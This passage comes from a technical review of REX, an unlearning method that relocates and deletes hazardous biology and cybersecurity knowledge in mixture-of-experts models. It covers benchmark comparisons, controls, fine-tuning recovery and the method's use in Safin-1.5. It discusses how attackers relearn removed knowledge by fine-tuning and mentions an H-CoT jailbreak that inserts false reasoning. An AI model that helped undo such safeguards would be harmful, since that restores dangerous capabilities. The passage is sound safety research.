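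Much of the biology loss was in neighbouring subjects. In Qwen3.5, accuracy on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while accuracy on all the others fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. RMU alone did much less damage to the neighbouring subjects. On Intern-S2, accuracy on them was 85.8% after RMU alone and 68.2% after the whole REX procedure. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU suppresses answers to the WMDP questions while deletion removes the wider body of knowledge. That may be true, but losing the wider knowledge would be a drawback for a developer who wants a public model to remain useful to medical students.

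The largest drop on any complete general test was in mathematics, which has little to do with cybersecurity. After Gemma 4 lost its cybersecurity experts and went through the cleanup, its score on the GSM8K school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Later fine-tuning raised it to 69.9%.

### The nine baselines

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine methods that change the original parameters: RMU, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, gradient ascent, WGA, SatImp, CEU and PDU. WGA and SatImp are variants of gradient ascent that weight each word by how confidently the model predicts it. CEU trains the model towards its own predictions with the correct word left out. PDU pushes the model's predictions on hazardous text towards complete uncertainty while trying to keep its error on general text under a fixed limit.

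The researchers excluded a method from the comparison if it cut any of four general test scores to less than half its original value. Gradient ascent and CEU were excluded in all six experiments, and WGA and SatImp in five. These four methods had no loss term to protect general ability, which probably explains most of the exclusions. Gradient difference has such a term but was still excluded in all three cybersecurity experiments.

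Among the methods that passed, REX had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six experiments and was within five points of the lowest in the others. No other method did as well across all six. RMU was the strongest on Qwen3.5 biology, at 44.1%, and PDU on Gemma 4 cybersecurity, at 25.1%.

However, the methods reduced general performance by different amounts. RMU left Qwen3.5's MMLU score unchanged at 82.4%, so a harsher setting might have removed more knowledge with a drop similar to REX's 5.2 points. On Gemma 4 biology, RMU scored lower than REX on WMDP (29.2% against 33.6%) and higher on MMLU (70.0% against 68.7%), but did worse on HellaSwag. The comparison also leaves out methods designed to withstand later fine-tuning, such as TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks.

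### Whether the new experts hold the knowledge

To test whether deleting any eight experts per layer would damage the model, Jin and colleagues ran a control on the Intern-S2 biology model before the RMU cleanup. They kept the new experts and deleted eight randomly chosen original ones from every layer, and repeated this five times. Biology accuracy averaged 78.9%, compared with 79.4% with nothing deleted. Deleting the new experts instead lowered it to 64.3%. MMLU was about 82% in both cases.

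This rules out the number of deleted experts as the explanation, but the control is easy to pass because the new experts receive at least 65% of the gate weight on biology text, while eight random experts out of 256 receive very little. As with Monet, a stricter control would delete other experts that receive the same share of the gate weight.

The other evidence is that reattaching the new experts raised the cleaned Qwen3.5 model's score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Because all its other parameters stayed the same, Jin and colleagues conclude that the new experts store the knowledge. These experts clearly matter, but before the cleanup the model scored 62.9% without them, so its remaining parameters could answer most of the questions.

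The RMU cleanup may explain why the gain was so large. RMU changed experts only in layers 7 to 9, where it makes hazardous text produce meaningless hidden states, and the new experts were not attached at the time. When they are reattached, the router sends them much of the biology text, which then largely bypasses the altered experts. Later layers may therefore receive usable hidden states again and retrieve facts they already stored. If so, part of the 48.4-point gain comes from lifting RMU's suppression, not from knowledge in the new experts. Reattaching the new experts only in layers 7 to 9 would help to separate these two effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

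### Fine-tuning with and without the new experts

The strongest claim for REX is that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't bring the knowledge back. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned all parameters of each model on the same 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, from which they had removed the life-science data. For Qwen3.5, the score on the biology questions rose from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU, but only from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX.

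The two models went through different procedures. For REX, the researchers reattached the new experts, fine-tuned the full model, and then deleted the experts again. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version can't, because it doesn't include the new experts.

A control in the paper comes much closer to the outside user's situation. The researchers took the reduced Qwen3.5 model, left the new experts out and gave it the same fine-tuning. Its score rose to 63.0%. To compare these results, one can calculate how much of the original removal is still there:

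share kept = (original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning)

- RMU: (83.2 − 78.3) / (83.2 − 44.1) = 4.9 / 39.1, or about 13%
- REX, with the new experts attached during fine-tuning: (83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 40.4 / 50.8, or about 80%
- REX, without them: (83.2 − 63.0) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 20.2 / 50.8, or about 40%

The table below shows the same calculation for all six experiments. Each cell gives the WMDP score after fine-tuning and, in brackets, the share of the removal that was kept.

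| Model and subject | RMU | REX, new experts absent during fine-tuning | REX, new experts attached, then deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 78.3% (13%) | 63.0% (40%) | 42.8% (80%) |
| Intern-S2, biology | 82.0% (3%) | 64.6% (35%) | 55.0% (53%) |
| Gemma 4, biology | 60.8% (36%) | 55.7% (51%) | 41.3% (83%) |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 40.6% (56%) | 35.9% (74%) | 27.3% (103%) |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 51.2% (33%) | 35.9% (71%) | 29.8% (89%) |
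| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 35.7% (63%) | 35.7% (71%) | 34.0% (79%) |

(The 103% means that the score fell slightly further during fine-tuning.)

Even without the new experts, REX ended 4 to 13 points below all the usable baselines in five of the six experiments. On Gemma 4 cybersecurity it had no advantage, since RMU reached the same score and PDU scored slightly lower. Deletion therefore gives some lasting protection against harmless fine-tuning, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

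The middle column also helps show which part of the removal lasts. Fine-tuning brought the reduced Qwen3.5 model to 63.0% on biology, almost the same as the 62.9% it scored after deletion and before the RMU cleanup. The corresponding scores for Intern-S2 are 64.6% and 64.3%. In both models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the effect of deletion. This is only an inference, because nobody fine-tuned a model after deletion alone. In Gemma 4, and in all the cybersecurity experiments, the scores stayed below the deletion-only level, so some of RMU's effect must have survived.

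Jin and colleagues argue that attaching the new experts during fine-tuning helps so much because the router sends hazardous material to them, so most of what the model learns from it is stored there and is removed with them at the second deletion. The bypass around RMU's changes may also help. While the new experts are attached, the model relies less on the altered experts to process hazardous text, so training is less likely to repair them. Without the new experts, all such text has to pass through the damaged layers, and even loosely related data may help to restore them.

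The procedure's advantage for a developer is that one fine-tuning run produces both a full model and a public one. With Qwen3.5, the full model scores 81.7% on biology, compared with 84.0% for the original model after the same training, and the public model scores 42.8%. The public model's MMLU score rose from 77.2% to 78.7%, and it followed instructions about as well as the fine-tuned original. But the public model's biology score also rose during fine-tuning, from 32.4% to 42.8% in Qwen3.5 and from 29.6% to 55.0% in Intern-S2.

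### Use in Safin-1.5

*Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same laboratory used REX in a complete model. The laboratory started from Safin-1, a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with a separate memory for safety training, and froze that memory while REX ran.

The original experiments removed one subject at a time. Zheng and colleagues used one set of new experts for both biology and cybersecurity. In each layer, they selected eight source experts for each subject. Where the two selections overlapped, they added the next-best candidates for the two subjects combined to reach 16. The 16 new experts enlarged each layer from 256 to 272. They scaled the source experts down to 0.3 and trained on about 40 million tokens of hazardous text, four fifths of it biology, and 27 million tokens of general text.

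They then ran the same comparison with 250 million tokens of fine-tuning:

| Version of Safin-1 | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6% | 58.3% | 82.3% |
| REX, before fine-tuning | 36.2% | 29.5% | 78.9% |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 81.7% | 47.2% | 82.4% |
| REX, new experts absent during fine-tuning | 64.0% | 41.8% | 80.7% |
| REX, new experts attached, then deleted | 40.8% | 32.5% | 80.2% |

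With REX, 90% of the biology removal remained after fine-tuning when the new experts were attached during it, and 40% remained when they were absent. Both figures are close to those for Qwen3.5. With RMU alone, 3.4% remained. The shared set of experts also worked for both biology and cybersecurity, but a developer could not use it to give someone access to biology without also giving them access to cybersecurity.

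Safin-1 then went through a round of safety training. Automated attackers looked for prompts that produced unsafe answers, and the developers trained the model on the successful ones. They updated the full version but attacked and evaluated the reduced one, so that they based their decisions on the model they would deploy. The final model, Safin-1.5, scored 43.7% on biology, about three points higher than before the safety training, and 33.2% on cybersecurity, about one point higher.

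REX may have made the safety training somewhat less effective. After the same kind of training, an attack called H-CoT, which inserts false reasoning into the prompt, succeeded 14% of the time against Safin-1.5 and 6% of the time against a version of Safin-1 without REX. Safin-1.5 also scored lower than that version on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (76.8% against 79.4%), but higher on instruction following (87.1% against 84.3%). Each model was trained only once, which is too little evidence to attribute these differences to REX.

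The Safin-1 results show that the procedure works in another model and with two subjects, but they are not an independent check because Cheng Jin is an author of both papers. As of December 2026, no group outside the laboratory appears to have published an assessment of REX.

### The missing test on hazardous text

No published experiment, including those in the REX paper's appendix and the Safin-1.5 report, tests relearning by fine-tuning a reduced REX model on hazardous text. All the recovery figures come from training on ordinary instruction data with the life sciences removed, or from general safety training. They measure how much knowledge might return by accident when a harmless user adapts the model, but an attacker would train the model on biology.

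The 250 million tokens are close to the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, but that attack used text about biological threats. They point out that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little, and suspect that good training data may be harder to obtain than computing power. REX's fine-tuning mixture did not include such data.

Experiments on other methods suggest that the choice of data could make a large difference. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), attackers have consistently undone current unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes an attack on Zephyr-7B that used samples from WMDP's biology documents. After three passes, a model unlearned with NPO rose from 26% to 51% on the biology questions, while one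 treated with the paper's immunisation method stayed at 26%. In the small attack in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Zephyr unlearned with RMU started near chance and regained 28 points. REX relies on RMU for much of its removal, and that part would probably disappear quickly.

That would return Qwen3.5 to roughly 63%, which it reached even without biology in the training data. How quickly the remaining 20 points would return is unknown. If a few hundred documents restored them, the deletion would have left most of the knowledge in an easily reactivated form. If they returned only as fast as a model learns new material, that would be good evidence of removal. Glarou and Jaggi's test would measure this by counting the tokens an attacker needs to match an ordinary model. But the usual reference, a copy of Qwen3.5 pretrained without the hazardous documents, isn't available.

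Deeb and Roger's relearning test would not need such a copy, provided that REX had targeted the facts held back from the attacker. A researcher should start the test from the public model that the developer delivers after the second deletion, because even the control without the new experts began at an earlier stage.

Deleting the new experts doesn't show how quickly an attacker could retrain the model to recover the knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs examples in which a model holds no information about a dataset but still recovers the relevant ability in a single training step. How fast a model relearns depends on what was removed, the state of the remaining weights, and the attacker's training procedure. In REX, the remaining weights include all the original experts and the attention layers that relocation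 never changed.
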